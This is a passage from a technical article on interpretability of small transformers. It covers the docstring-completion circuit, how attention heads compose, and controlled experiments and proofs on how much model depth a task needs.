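With the random-docstring corruption, the name `load` had no effect. Information about `size` mattered at its own position before the second layer and at the final `param` afterwards. Head 1.4 also moves this information, this time acting as an induction head. The current token is `param`, so the head attends to the token that followed the previous `param`, which is `size`.

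The three main experiments could not detect the earlier head that marks `size` as preceded by `param`, because `param` is the same in every prompt. The researchers replaced the second `param` in an additional test, inspected the attention patterns in the first layer, and settled on head 0.2. They are less confident about this head than about the others.

An ordinary induction head would now raise the probability of `size`, but in this circuit the copied name becomes part of the movers' query at the final position. Their keys at `files` contain the mark left by head 2.0. The query and the key both refer to `size`, so the movers attend to `files` and copy `files`.

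| Head | Layer | Reads from | Writes to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | First | Second `param` | `size` in the docstring | Marks `size` as preceded by `param` |
| 1.4 | Second | `size` in the docstring | Final `param` | Supplies the name to look up |
| 1.4 | Second | `size` in the definition | The comma after it | Moves the name one token on |
| 2.0 | Third | That comma | `files` in the definition | Marks `files` as following `size` |
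| 3.0 and 3.6 | Fourth | `files` in the definition | Final `param` | Raise the logit of `files` |

The circuit uses all three forms of composition. Head 0.2 affects the keys of head 1.4 (key composition), and head 1.4 affects the movers' queries (query composition). On the definition side, head 2.0 moves what head 1.4 wrote (value composition), and the result affects the movers' keys.

Several other heads help. The prompt contains two earlier docstring lines, so a simple induction head should attend equally to `load` and `size`. Head 1.4 attends much more to `size`, the more recent name. This preference seems to depend little on position embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position, because swapping those of the two names barely changed the head's attention.

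The information comes from head 0.4 instead. It gives roughly the same score to every position it can read from, so at position $n$ each gets about $1/n$ of its attention. The pattern therefore depends on how far into the text a token is. When Heimersheim and Janiak swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at the two names, head 1.4's preference reversed. This is good evidence because they changed nothing else.

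Head 1.2 appears to reduce the movers' attention to names in the docstring, which would otherwise lead them to copy `size` again. Its effect is small, at most 0.2 in logit difference at any tested position.

### Two functions in one head

In the circuit, head 1.4 acts as an induction head at `param` and as a previous-token head at a comma. To see what determines its behavior, Heimersheim and Janiak built short prompts in which the same token appears before and after three different words. At the token's second appearance, a pure induction head would attend to the first of the three words, and a pure previous-token head would attend to the third.

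Head 1.4 attended to the first word when the repeated token was `param`. It did the same for a line break followed by six spaces, which plays a similar role in another docstring style. With a comma, it attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. With most ordinary words, such as `lemon`, it attended to the start of the text, which the researchers take to mean that the head is inactive.

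The head's behavior depends on more than the current token. When an equals sign came just before the second comma, the head behaved like an induction head again. Heimersheim and Janiak suggest that this helps with default values such as `size=None`, where the token before the comma is not an argument name.

Later experiments on this head used 5,000 prompts from the model's training data and found more behaviours, including attention from one line's indentation to a similar indentation earlier in the text. The experiments also tested whether the two known functions matter outside docstrings by forcing the head to attend only to the start of the text at one position. The share of correct predictions fell from 93% to 25% on a set of induction prompts, and from 100% to 80% on a set that relied on the previous-token function. A label such as "induction head" therefore describes what head 1.4 does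 on some texts, and removing the head during a search will damage several unrelated skills at once.

### Measuring the connections between heads

Patching a head's output shows that the head matters, but not which later heads use the output. For the circuit above, the researchers inferred most connections from where each head writes and where later heads attend. The composition score, which Elhage and colleagues compute from the weights alone, is a more direct measure. For key composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, and before subtracting the random baseline, it is

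$$C_K = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F \; \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}.$$

The matrix $W_{OV}^{(1)}$ turns what the earlier head reads into what it writes, and $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ combines the later head's query and key weights. The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Query composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{(2)}$, and value composition uses $W_{OV}^{(2)}$ in its place.

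In the simplest case, the earlier head writes only along a vector $u$ and the later head's keys read only along a vector $b$. The score is then the absolute cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the later head reads exactly the direction the earlier one writes, and 0 if the two are perpendicular. Random matrices score about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in a stream with $d$ dimensions, so the baseline is about 0.044 at the width used here.

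The scores work less well in larger models. *Talking Heads* found that pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small known from earlier work to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Splitting each head's matrix into components that each write along a single direction helped a lot. One component of head 8.6 then scored five standard deviations above that head's average for its connection to head 9.9. With this method, *Talking Heads* found clear channels for query and value composition, but not for key composition, which includes the link between a previous-token head and an induction head.

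*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces* (2026) points to a weakness in the formula. Dividing by the norms removes the matrices' overall scale, but the directions in which they stretch vectors most still dominate the result. Two heads that share a weaker but important channel could therefore get a low score.

Heimersheim and Janiak used a score based on patching instead. They gave a later head the corrupted output of one earlier head in place of the clean output, and measured how much the later head's output changed. With this score, they found that head 1.2 affects the movers. The score holds only for the prompts used, which is useful for tracing a particular task because a score computed from weights would also count connections that head 1.4 uses for indentation or ordinary prose.

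### Are these heads enough?

To test the whole circuit, Heimersheim and Janiak patched all heads outside it with activations from corrupted prompts and counted how often the model still chose the right name.

| Heads left intact | Right name chosen |
|---|---|
| Random choice among the six names | 17% |
| Eight heads: the five in the table of the circuit, plus 0.4, 0.5 and 1.2 | 42% |
| The eight plus 1.0 | 48% |
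| The eight plus 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| Full model | 56% |
| Full model without 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

The eleven-head version slightly beats the full model, but this doesn't show that it is complete. Heads 0.0 and 2.2 make the full model worse at this task, so patching them raises the score in any test. It is fairer to compare against the 72% that the model reaches without them. Measured from chance, the eight heads recover 45% of that performance and the eleven heads recover 75%. Heimersheim and Janiak say that their circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance.

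*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) repeated the test but replaced the other heads' outputs with their averages over corrupted prompts. The eight heads scored 0.54 and the eleven heads 0.66, on a scale where removing every head gave 0, so the larger set again scored higher. However, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the docstring circuit and two others in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, and found that such scores are highly sensitive to small changes in how researchers remove the rest of the model.

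The sufficiency test also checks only part of what the circuit diagram shows. *Docstring official*, a documentation page for a circuit-testing library, notes that the original test patched whole heads, not the specific connections between them. Head 0.5 could therefore pass information straight to a mover by a route that the explanation does not include, and the test would not detect it.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested the model's connections with ACDC, an algorithm it introduced. ACDC goes through the connections one at a time and removes each one that can be cut with little change to the output. The model has 1,377 connections, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. The corrupted prompts in this test had random names in both the definition and the docstring.

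| Part of the model left intact | Connections | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 |
| The eight heads with all their connections | 464 | −0.62 |
| Only the connections in the hand-made circuit | 37 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, larger result | 258 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, searching for a high logit difference | 98 | 0.32 |
| ACDC, smallest result | 34 | −1.7 |

A negative average is consistent with the 42% success rate. The measure compares the right name with the strongest wrong one, so the average can fall below zero while the model still picks the right name far more often than chance. But −1.6 is a poor value, because the right name gets only about a fifth of the probability of the strongest wrong name. The 37 connections clearly leave out some that the model needs. A set of 98 comes close to the full model, although the search that found it optimized for this same measure.

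ACDC supports the choice of main heads. Without being given them in advance, it found heads 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6 in its smallest result. It missed heads 0.2 and 0.4, as any patching method would with these prompts, because their relevant output is the same in the clean and corrupted text. It also treated all token positions together, so it could not separate the two functions of head 1.4.

### Counting the layers

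The longest chain in the circuit shows how many attention layers this algorithm needs. Each side has a chain of three heads:

$$\text{definition: } 1.4 \to 2.0 \to 3.0 \qquad\qquad \text{docstring: } 0.2 \to 1.4 \to 3.0$$

Head 0.5 is the complication. It affects the logit difference by up to 1.1 and acts on `size` in the definition before head 1.4 reads it. Including it gives a chain of four, with one head in every layer of the model:

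$$0.5 \to 1.4 \to 2.0 \to 3.0$$

However, head 0.5 does almost no moving of information. Heimersheim and Janiak forced it to attend only to the current token at every position, and the logit difference fell by less than 0.1. What remains is a fixed re-encoding of each token's own vector, and a later head could do that itself. Write $x$ for the token vector, $M$ for the matrix that head 0.5 applies, and $W$ for the matrix with which a later head reads the stream. Leaving aside the rescaling before each layer, the later head computes

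$$(x + xM)\,W = x\,\big[(I + M)\,W\big].$$

Training could store the product in square brackets directly in the later head's weights, which would make head 0.5 unnecessary. So head 0.5 doesn't count as a level of composition, and three levels remain.

A three-layer model could in principle run the same algorithm. Its first layer would mark `size` in the docstring as preceded by `param` and move `size` in the definition to the comma. Its second layer would contain the induction head and the head that carries the mark to `files`, and its third layer would contain the movers. A single head that attends two tokens back could replace heads 1.4 and 2.0, making the definition side one step shorter, but the docstring side would still need three steps.

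The three-layer arrangement needs two heads for the two functions that head 1.4 performs alone in the four-layer model. Head 1.4 can perform both because both happen in the second layer. In the three-layer arrangement, the previous-token function on the definition side has to happen in the first layer and induction in the second. A three-layer model also has fewer heads in total, 24 compared with 32.

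The count of three levels is also somewhat uncertain. It is the length of the algorithm that the researchers identified, but the 37 known connections are not enough to do the task well, and the missing ones might form a longer chain.

Heimersheim and Janiak noticed the mismatch between three levels and four layers. When a reader asked about it under the post, they replied that it was a coincidence that only the four-layer model had learned the task, and predicted that a three-layer model would learn it too if it were wider or had more heads. Nanda said he would not be surprised if the three-layer model was technically capable of the task but lacked the data or capacity to learn it, given the 22 billion training tokens and the narrow residual stream. These explanations are plausible, but neither reply reports a training run that varies the width, the number of heads or the amount of data.

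The same reply reports that three-layer models with GELU MLPs, otherwise built like the attention-only ones, "can do the task just fine". These models do all their lookups with three layers of attention, so the task itself doesn't require a fourth attention layer. A three-layer attention-only model of the same width might still be unable to do the task, because the MLPs add a non-linear step and many more weights. If the MLPs' hidden layers are four times as wide as the residual stream, as in GPT-2 Small, the layers of the three-layer GELU model contain more than twice as many weights as those of the four-layer attention-only model.

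## Separating depth from width, parameters and training

In the docstring case, a four-layer model beat a three-layer one at a task that seems to need only three levels of composition. The proposed explanations were a narrow residual stream, too few heads and too little data. Any performance gap between models of different depths could have similar explanations, because an extra layer changes several things at once. In Nanda's toy models, a fourth attention layer adds one more sequential step, but also eight heads and about a million weights. It may also change which learning rate works best and how quickly the model learns. Control experiments vary these factors one at a time.

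### Widening the shallow model

The simplest control is to give the shallow model at least as many heads as the deeper one. The four-layer toy model has 32 heads, so a three-layer model with 11 heads per layer would have 33, and slightly more weights in its layers. If that model still fails where the four-layer one succeeds, a shortage of heads doesn't explain the difference.

The shallow model's residual stream may also be too narrow to hold the intermediate results, which is a reason to test a wider one. This control is less clean because widening the stream also enlarges the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 512, the two tables hold about 51 million weights, while the four attention layers hold only 4.2 million. A three-layer model needs a width of 591 to have as many attention weights as the four-layer model, and that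 extra width adds about 8 million weights to the tables. It is therefore better to add heads first and widen the stream in a separate run.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. The answers were in reverse order, and hints showed which digits belong together. One-layer models were perfect on the lengths they had trained on but failed on the 40-digit sums, no matter how many heads the researchers added to widen them.

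More width didn't help here, but that is weak evidence that one layer cannot do the task, because training rewarded only the shorter sums. Once a model gets all of those right, further training does little to move it toward a method that also works on longer ones.

### Matching the total number of parameters

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, held the total number of parameters fixed and varied the number of layers. They built three families of models, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. To pay for extra layers, they gave each MLP fewer hidden units and left the width of the stream and the attention heads in each layer as they were. With $A$ for the attention weights in a layer, $\beta$ for the weights that each hidden unit needs, $d_{\text{ff}}$ for the number of hidden units and $E$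 for the weights in the token tables, the total is

$$N = n_{\text{layers}}\,(\beta\, d_{\text{ff}} + A) + E.$$

For each number of layers, they chose the $d_{\text{ff}}$ that keeps $N$ constant.

They trained every model on about 131 billion tokens of web text and then fine-tuned it on four tasks that test new combinations of familiar parts. One of these, COGS, asks for a logical representation of a sentence. The word "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in the fine-tuning data and then as an object in the test. Another task asks the model to turn active sentences into passive ones. These are the results for the largest family, with one run for each depth:

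| Layers | Hidden units in each MLP | Perplexity | COGS accuracy | Passive sentences, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99,000 | 28.4 | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 49,000 | 18.6 | 66.2% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 24,000 | 15.9 | 72.4% | 89.8% |
| 6 | 15,000 | 15.2 | 75.1% | 18.8% |
| 12 | 6,998 | 14.6 | 76.3% | 81.0% |
| 24 | 2,816 | 14.4 | 78.0% | 89.6% |
| 32 | 1,770 | 14.7 | 78.8% | 90.2% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Adding a second layer lowered the loss by 0.42 nats, and the next 22 layers together lowered it by another 0.26. The best depth for perplexity grew with model size, from 5 layers in the smallest family to 12 and then 24 in larger ones. Beyond the best depth, perplexity rose slowly, which Petty and colleagues link to MLPs becoming too narrow.

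On COGS, depth helped mostly with familiar words in new positions. Even the deepest of the largest models consistently failed on new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in the fine-tuning data, so a higher score in the table is not good evidence that the model has learned to perform more steps.

The design matches the models' total number of weights but not their number of heads, which matters for Nanda's question. Each layer in the largest family has 64 heads, so the one-layer model has 64 and the 24-layer model has 1,536. The attention weights grow from about 4 million to about 100 million. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the one-layer model is bad at the tasks because it has too few heads.

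More recent comparisons at fixed size also suggest that depth helps up to a point. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a 36-layer model is consistently better than a wider 9-layer one. Both have 1.01 billion parameters outside the token tables. In *The Depth Delusion* (2026), at about seven billion parameters, a 32-layer model has a lower test loss (2.298 nats) than a narrower 64-layer model with slightly more parameters (2.417 nats).

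The two results are compatible, but the second should be treated with caution because it compares two runs, and the training settings may have suited one shape better. In the *Index SLM Technical Report*, for example, raising only the peak learning rate of a one-billion-parameter model from 0.0002 to 0.0005 gave an advantage that lasted throughout training. A fair comparison between depths therefore requires tuning the learning rate for each.

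### Adding MLPs

An attention-only model may fail because it lacks a non-linear step. The three-layer GELU models that can complete docstrings have this step, but they also have many more weights.

To separate the effect of the non-linearity from that of the extra weights, one could also train a three-layer attention-only model with 24 heads per layer and compare it with the GELU model, which has eight heads and an MLP in each layer. The two models would be about the same size, because at a width of 512 an MLP with 2,048 hidden units has about as many weights as 16 heads of the size used in the toy models. The non-linearity probably matters if only the GELU model learns the docstring task, whereas extra weights were enough if both models learn it.

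MLPs can't replace every missing attention layer. In a one-layer model, no head comes after the MLP, so the MLP can combine what the heads have brought to a position but can't change where they attend. The one-layer model in the table above has 99,000 hidden units and still does far worse than the two-layer model, which fits this limit. The comparison isn't a direct test, however, because all the models in that experiment have MLPs.

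### Training longer and changing the seed

A shallow model that fails a task may be able to learn it, but more slowly than a deeper one. The obvious control is to keep training it until its score on the task stops improving, but the score can start rising again after a long plateau. This happens in grokking, where a model fits its training examples early and starts to get new ones right only much later. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which transformers learned to combine two facts without writing out the steps, but only through grokking. Stopping those runs early would have wrongly suggested that the models couldn't learn the task.

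Petty and colleagues fine-tuned each deeper model from the point in training when its perplexity equalled the final perplexity of a shallower one. In the 134-million-parameter family, the deeper models still did better on COGS, up to about six layers. They also did better than shallower models with equal loss on the fine-tuning data. Both checks used one run per condition, but they make it unlikely that depth helped on COGS only by making the models better at predicting text in general.

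Judging the effect of depth from single runs is risky. In the table above, the four-layer model correctly turns 89.8% of sentences into the passive, but the six-layer model does so for only 18.8%. Two extra layers are unlikely to have made the task so much harder.

Zhao and colleagues trained models from hundreds of seeds at each size to see how large this effect can be. On the addition task, the runs at many sizes fell into two clusters, one that did well on longer sums and one that did badly. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss, so they are not just a product of strict scoring.

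With eight heads per layer, the first highly successful runs appeared at three layers, but only deeper models succeeded in most runs. A researcher who trained one model at each depth would probably have overestimated how many layers the task needs.

Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in pretrained models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with 80 different seeds, then continued training on text that was 10% multiple-choice questions. Only some of the models learned the answer format, but the 1.5-billion-parameter version learned it consistently.

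The number of failed runs limits how strong a conclusion can be. If a fraction $p$ of training runs would succeed, the probability that $n$ runs all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the success rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%, and 20 failures with up to 14%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 failures. Even then, the limit applies only to the training procedure used.

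### Training the shallow model on the task alone

A language model has to use its heads and weights for everything in its training text. A small one may fail at a particular task because learning other skills reduced the average loss more. Training it on that task alone makes all its heads and weights available for the task. If the model then succeeds, its depth was sufficient, at least for the version of the task in the training data.

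Indirect object identification, the task of naming Mary as the person John gave a drink to, is a good example. Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that GPT-2 Small does this with a circuit of several types of attention head spread over many of its 12 layers. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) reduced the task to its bare pattern and trained tiny models on it from scratch.

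Each sequence begins with a start marker and two different names, then repeats one of them. At a final marker, the model must give the name that appeared only once. After "John Mary Mary" the answer is "John", and after "John Mary John" it is "Mary". With six names there are 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them. The models had no MLPs and a residual stream of only eight dimensions.

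A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. This makes sense, because a head uses the same matrices for every name it reads. If those matrices raise a name's logit, attending to the repeated name's second occurrence favours the wrong answer, and ignoring it leaves the two names tied. If they lower it, names that aren't in the sequence get higher logits than the two that are.

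A one-layer model with two heads reached perfect accuracy. Adhikari found that the first head attends about equally to the first two names and raises both. The second gives about half its attention to the repeated name in third place, and its output points roughly toward the right name and away from the wrong one. With $c$ for the vector of the right name and $w$ for that of the wrong one, the sum is approximately

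$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c.$$

The cancellation is not exact, because the second head also writes a little in other directions.

Adhikari also reports that the second head attends to whichever of the first two names is not repeated. This can only hold as an average over many pairs of names. In a one-layer model, the attention scores of the first two names don't depend on the third, so for a given pair in a given order, the head must divide its attention between them in the same ratio whichever one is repeated. The task doesn't require this selectivity, because it is enough for one head to raise the logits of both names and the other to lower the logit of whatever name is in third place.

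That solution works because the repeated name is always in the same place, which isn't always true in natural text. In "Mary and John went to the shop. John, who had just seen Anna, gave a drink to", a head that suppresses the most recent name would suppress "Anna" and would not help choose between Mary and John. One head could instead mark the second "John" as a repeat and a head in a later layer could use that mark, which takes two layers. Other one-layer shortcuts may exist, but the symbolic experiment doesn't test them. It also has no held-out sequences, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model could handle a name it had not trained on.

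So one layer is enough for the fixed format, but the number of layers needed for natural sentences is still unknown. GPT-2 Small's long circuit doesn't show how many are needed, since that model learned the task along with everything else in its training text.

Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer. It solved the task too, but through composition. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's query input cut accuracy by about 100%. Removing it from the value input cut accuracy by about 93%, and removing it from the key input by about 27%. The 2025 preprint concluded that the model relies on query and value composition, but the version published at an Association for Computational Linguistics workshop (Adhikari, 2026) attributes the result mainly to query-key interactions.

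The exact type of composition is therefore uncertain, but the model clearly depends on its second layer receiving the first layer's result. The one-layer model shows that the task doesn't need two layers, though someone who had studied only the two-layer model might have concluded that it does.

### Repeating layers instead of adding them

Widening a shallow model adds weights without adding sequential steps. Looped models do the reverse by applying the same layers several times. If $f$ is a block of two layers and $x$ is the token vectors, a model that runs the block three times computes $f(f(f(x)))$, which is six layers of sequential computation with the weights of two.

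A looped model, which runs the same block of layers several times, can be compared with two ordinary models. The first runs the block once, so it has the same number of weights but fewer steps. The second has separate weights for every step, so it has the same depth but more weights. If the looped model beats the first and matches the second, extra steps explain its advantage over the first better than extra weights do.

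*Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (2021) gave an early sign that this might work, finding that models which share weights between layers did better on its tasks than otherwise similar models without sharing. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons directly, using models trained on adding three-digit numbers, a k-hop task with up to 32 lookups, and symbolic versions of school maths problems.

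| Task | One layer, run once | The same layer, repeated | Ordinary deep model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 times) | 100.0% (12 layers) |
| 32 lookups in a chain | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 times) | 99.6% (6 layers) |
| School maths problems | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 times) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

Guessing would score at least 25% on the lookups and about 14% on the maths problems. On all three tasks, repeating one layer worked about as well as training a separate layer for every step, so the ordinary one-layer models didn't fail because they had too few weights. Depth beyond four layers added little on the maths task, where an ordinary four-layer model scored 71.3%, only two points below the eight-layer one.

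*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) extends this to problems that need more steps than those in training. On a task about which nodes of a graph are connected, a looped model succeeded beyond its training range, while fixed-depth models barely did. On two other tasks, the looped model came within two points of fixed-depth models with 4 to 6.4 times as many parameters.

#### Looped language models

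Predicting natural text requires a lot of stored knowledge, so extra weights should help more there than on these tasks. Saunshi and colleagues tested this with language models trained on 250 billion tokens. Their main baseline has 24 layers and about a billion parameters, and one of their looped models runs four layers six times.

| Measure | 4 layers, run once | 4 layers, run 6 times | 24 separate layers |
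|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 10.12 | 8.79 | 7.40 |
| Questions from memory | 1.8% | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Questions about a given passage | 13.8% | 26.2% | 33.9% |
| Maths word problems | 9.7% | 24.8% | 29.3% |
| Reasoning primitives | 19.4% | 56.9% | 47.5% |

The reasoning primitives are short puzzles such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?", which the model can answer by following the assignments. To compare the tasks, Saunshi and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the shallow and deep models looping closes:

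$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{looped} - \text{shallow}}{\text{deep} - \text{shallow}}$$

For the four-layer model, the share is 48% for perplexity, 52% for questions from memory, 77% for maths problems and 133% for the reasoning primitives. This fits the idea that memory depends on the number of weights, while multi-step problems depend more on the number of steps.

A model with 24 separate layers could compute anything the looped model can, by learning identical weights in each block of four layers, so the last figure can't reflect an ability that only looping provides. A further experiment suggests that the difference comes from training. Saunshi and colleagues retrained the 24-layer model while encouraging successive blocks of four layers to have similar weights. With the stronger of two settings, perplexity barely changed, at 7.38, but the score on the reasoning primitives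 rose from 47.5% to 57.2%, so the original run had not learned everything its depth and size allowed. Depth gaps between language models can arise in the same way, when the deeper model's training happens to favour a useful method.

#### A follow-up at equal depth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the value of separate weights more systematically. They trained 116 models at six compute budgets, and every model applied 20 layers in sequence. The ordinary models had 20 separate layers. The looped ones had two separate layers at each end and a shared block in the middle, which ran two, four or eight times. The researchers fitted the validation loss with a formula that depends on the number of training tokens and on an effective number of weights:

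$$N_{\text{eff}} = r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}} + N_{\text{once}}.$$

Here $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number of weights in the repeated block, $N_{\text{once}}$ is the number the model uses once, $r is the number of repetitions, and $\varphi$ is a fitted exponent. A looped model should reach the same loss as an ordinary model with $N_{\text{eff}}$ weights trained on the same number of tokens. Running a block four times would lower the loss as much as using four separate blocks if $\varphi$ were 1, and the repetitions would add nothing if it were 0.

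The fit gave $\varphi = 0.46$, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Running a block four times was therefore worth about $4^{0.46} \approx 1.9$ separate blocks. By this estimate, a looped model with 410 million parameters that runs its block four times performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

All the models apply 20 layers, so this result shows how much extra weights help when the number of steps stays the same. The clearest case is a pair of larger models of equal width, both trained on 47 billion tokens. The ordinary one had 1.14 billion parameters outside the token tables, the looped one had 464 million, and the ordinary model's loss was 0.061 nats lower. When an ordinary deep model is compared with a shallow one, some of the deep model's advantage will therefore come from its extra weights rather than its depth.

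The follow-up did not reproduce the advantage on reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues used some of the same maths problems and variable puzzles, and trained the best model of each type with three seeds at the largest compute budget in their main sweep. Differences on these tasks stayed within the variation between seeds. They consider the matter unresolved, which seems right because the advantage may appear only with more training. The billion-parameter baseline of Saunshi and colleagues used about 70 times as much compute, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The two studies also scored the tasks differently, one by accuracy and the other by the loss on the correct answer.

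The value of 0.46 also depends on the loop's design. It rose to 0.65 when Schwethelm and colleagues let two parallel residual streams carry information between repetitions, and fell to 0.38 when they trained the block using only the later repetitions.

Ouyang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Loopback Transformer*, also changed how the model combines the results of successive repetitions. Their looped models had a lower validation loss than ordinary transformers that applied the same number of layers, with 40% to 75% as many parameters outside the token tables and output layer. They tested this at five sizes from 191 million to 3 billion parameters. However, the ordinary transformers used standard residual addition, so the two kinds of model differed both in looping and in how they combined results. The new way of combining results might improve an ordinary model as well.

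### Which claims the controls support

The table compares each result with three claims about depth: that a shallower model cannot do the task, that a shallower model did not learn the task, and that a particular model spreads the task over many layers.

| Control | Result | Claim about depth |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the shallow model | One-layer models failed on longer sums at every width that Zhao and colleagues tried | Supports "did not learn"; makes a lack of width an unlikely cause |
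| Match total parameters | With 374 million parameters, perplexity was 28.4 at one layer and 14.4 at 24 (Petty and colleagues) | Supports "did not learn"; leaves the number of heads as a possible cause |
| Add MLPs | Three-layer GELU models complete docstrings | Refutes "cannot" for three-layer models with MLPs |
| Train longer, or compare at equal perplexity | Deeper models stayed ahead on COGS up to about six layers (Petty and colleagues) | Supports "did not learn"; better general prediction doesn't explain the gap |
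| Vary the seed | Successful runs on longer sums first appeared at three layers, before most runs succeeded (Zhao and colleagues) | Supports "did not learn" below three layers; refutes "cannot" at three |
| Train on the task alone | One layer with two heads solved the symbolic naming task, while a two-layer model used composition (Adhikari) | Refutes "cannot" for the fixed format; the two-layer model supports "spreads out" |
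| Repeat the same layers | On 32 lookups, one layer scored 49.0% when run once and 99.5% when run six times (Saunshi and colleagues) | Supports "did not learn" with fewer steps; a lack of weights doesn't explain the failure |
| Add weights at equal depth | An ordinary model's loss was 0.061 nats lower than a looped model's (Schwethelm and colleagues) | Supports none of the three; shows that extra weights help without extra steps |

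## Proving that a task needs more layers

A depth lower bound is a proof that no choice of weights lets a model with L layers do a task. It holds only for models up to a stated size. For transformers, size usually means the number of attention heads in a layer times the width of their vectors times the precision, which is the number of bits the model uses for each number.

The limit on width and precision is essential because most of these proofs let an MLP compute any function of the vector at its position, so that the results also hold for real MLPs. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) points out that a model as wide as its input is long could then gather the whole input at one position, where the MLP could compute the answer. Unlimited precision would have a similar effect, because the digits of a single number could encode an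 entire text.

### Counting peaks in feed-forward networks

In 2016, Matus Telgarsky proved a depth bound for plain feed-forward networks, which have no attention. Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. The proof uses the tent function, whose graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

$$m(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & 0 \le x \le \tfrac12 \\ 2 - 2x & \tfrac12 < x \le 1 \end{cases}$$

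Two ReLU units are enough to compute it, since $m(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$ on this interval.

Applying $m$ to its own output gives a function with two peaks. As $x$ goes from 0 to ½, $m(x)$ rises from 0 to 1, so the graph of $m(m(x))$ forms a complete tent. As $x$ goes from ½ to 1, $m(x)$ falls from 1 back to 0, which forms a second tent. Each further application doubles the number of peaks again.

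| Times applied (k) | Peaks | Where they are | Straight pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/4, 3/4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | odd multiples of 1/16 | 16 |

After k applications there are $2^{k-1}$ peaks and $2^k$ straight pieces. A network with k layers of two units each can produce them all.

A shallow network needs wide layers to produce this many straight pieces. A layer of $w$ units can bend each piece in at most $w$ places, so it multiplies the number of pieces by at most $w+1$, and $L$ layers give at most $(w+1)^L$ pieces. For $k = 20$, the graph has 1,048,576 pieces. Twenty layers can produce it with 40 units in total, but two layers need at least 1,023 units each, and a single layer needs at least 1,048,575.

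Requiring only an approximation doesn't help much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the theorem for the tent function applied $L^2+2$ times. For large enough $L$, a network with at most $L$ layers and $2^L$ units has an average error of at least 1/32 over the interval. Its output can have at most $2^{L^2}$ linear pieces, a quarter of the number it needs, so its graph cuts straight across many of the peaks.

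This theorem compares L layers with roughly $L^2$, so it doesn't show what one extra layer can do. For every depth $k \ge 2$ and number of inputs $d \ge 2$, *Every Layer Counts* (2026) constructs a function that a ReLU network of depth $k+1$ can compute with a width of at most $Cd^4$, where $C$ is a constant. A network of depth $k$ needs a width above $2^d/(2d(k-1))$ to approximate the function to within a constant error. However, the proof uses inputs whose distances from zero all grow faster than any fixed power of $d$.

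Proofs that a transformer needs more layers bound how much information attention can move between positions. Counting peaks doesn't help if the proof lets each MLP compute any function, because a single MLP could then compute a tent function applied many times.

### Why one layer is not enough for induction

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* turns the induction task into a communication problem between two people. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob has a number from 1 to k and wants to know the bit at that position. Only Alice may send a message, and she doesn't know Bob's number.

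She must send at least k bits. With a shorter message, two different lists would produce the same message, and Bob would give the wrong answer for one of them at a position where they differ.

The proof shows that a small one-layer model that could do induction would let Alice get away with a shorter message:

1. Alice and Bob write a text together. Alice's bits fill every second position. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and the text ends with another question mark. If Alice has 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the text is `0 1 ? 0 0 1 0 1 ?`.
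2. An induction head at the final question mark should find the earlier one and predict what followed it. That is the bit Bob wants, here 0.
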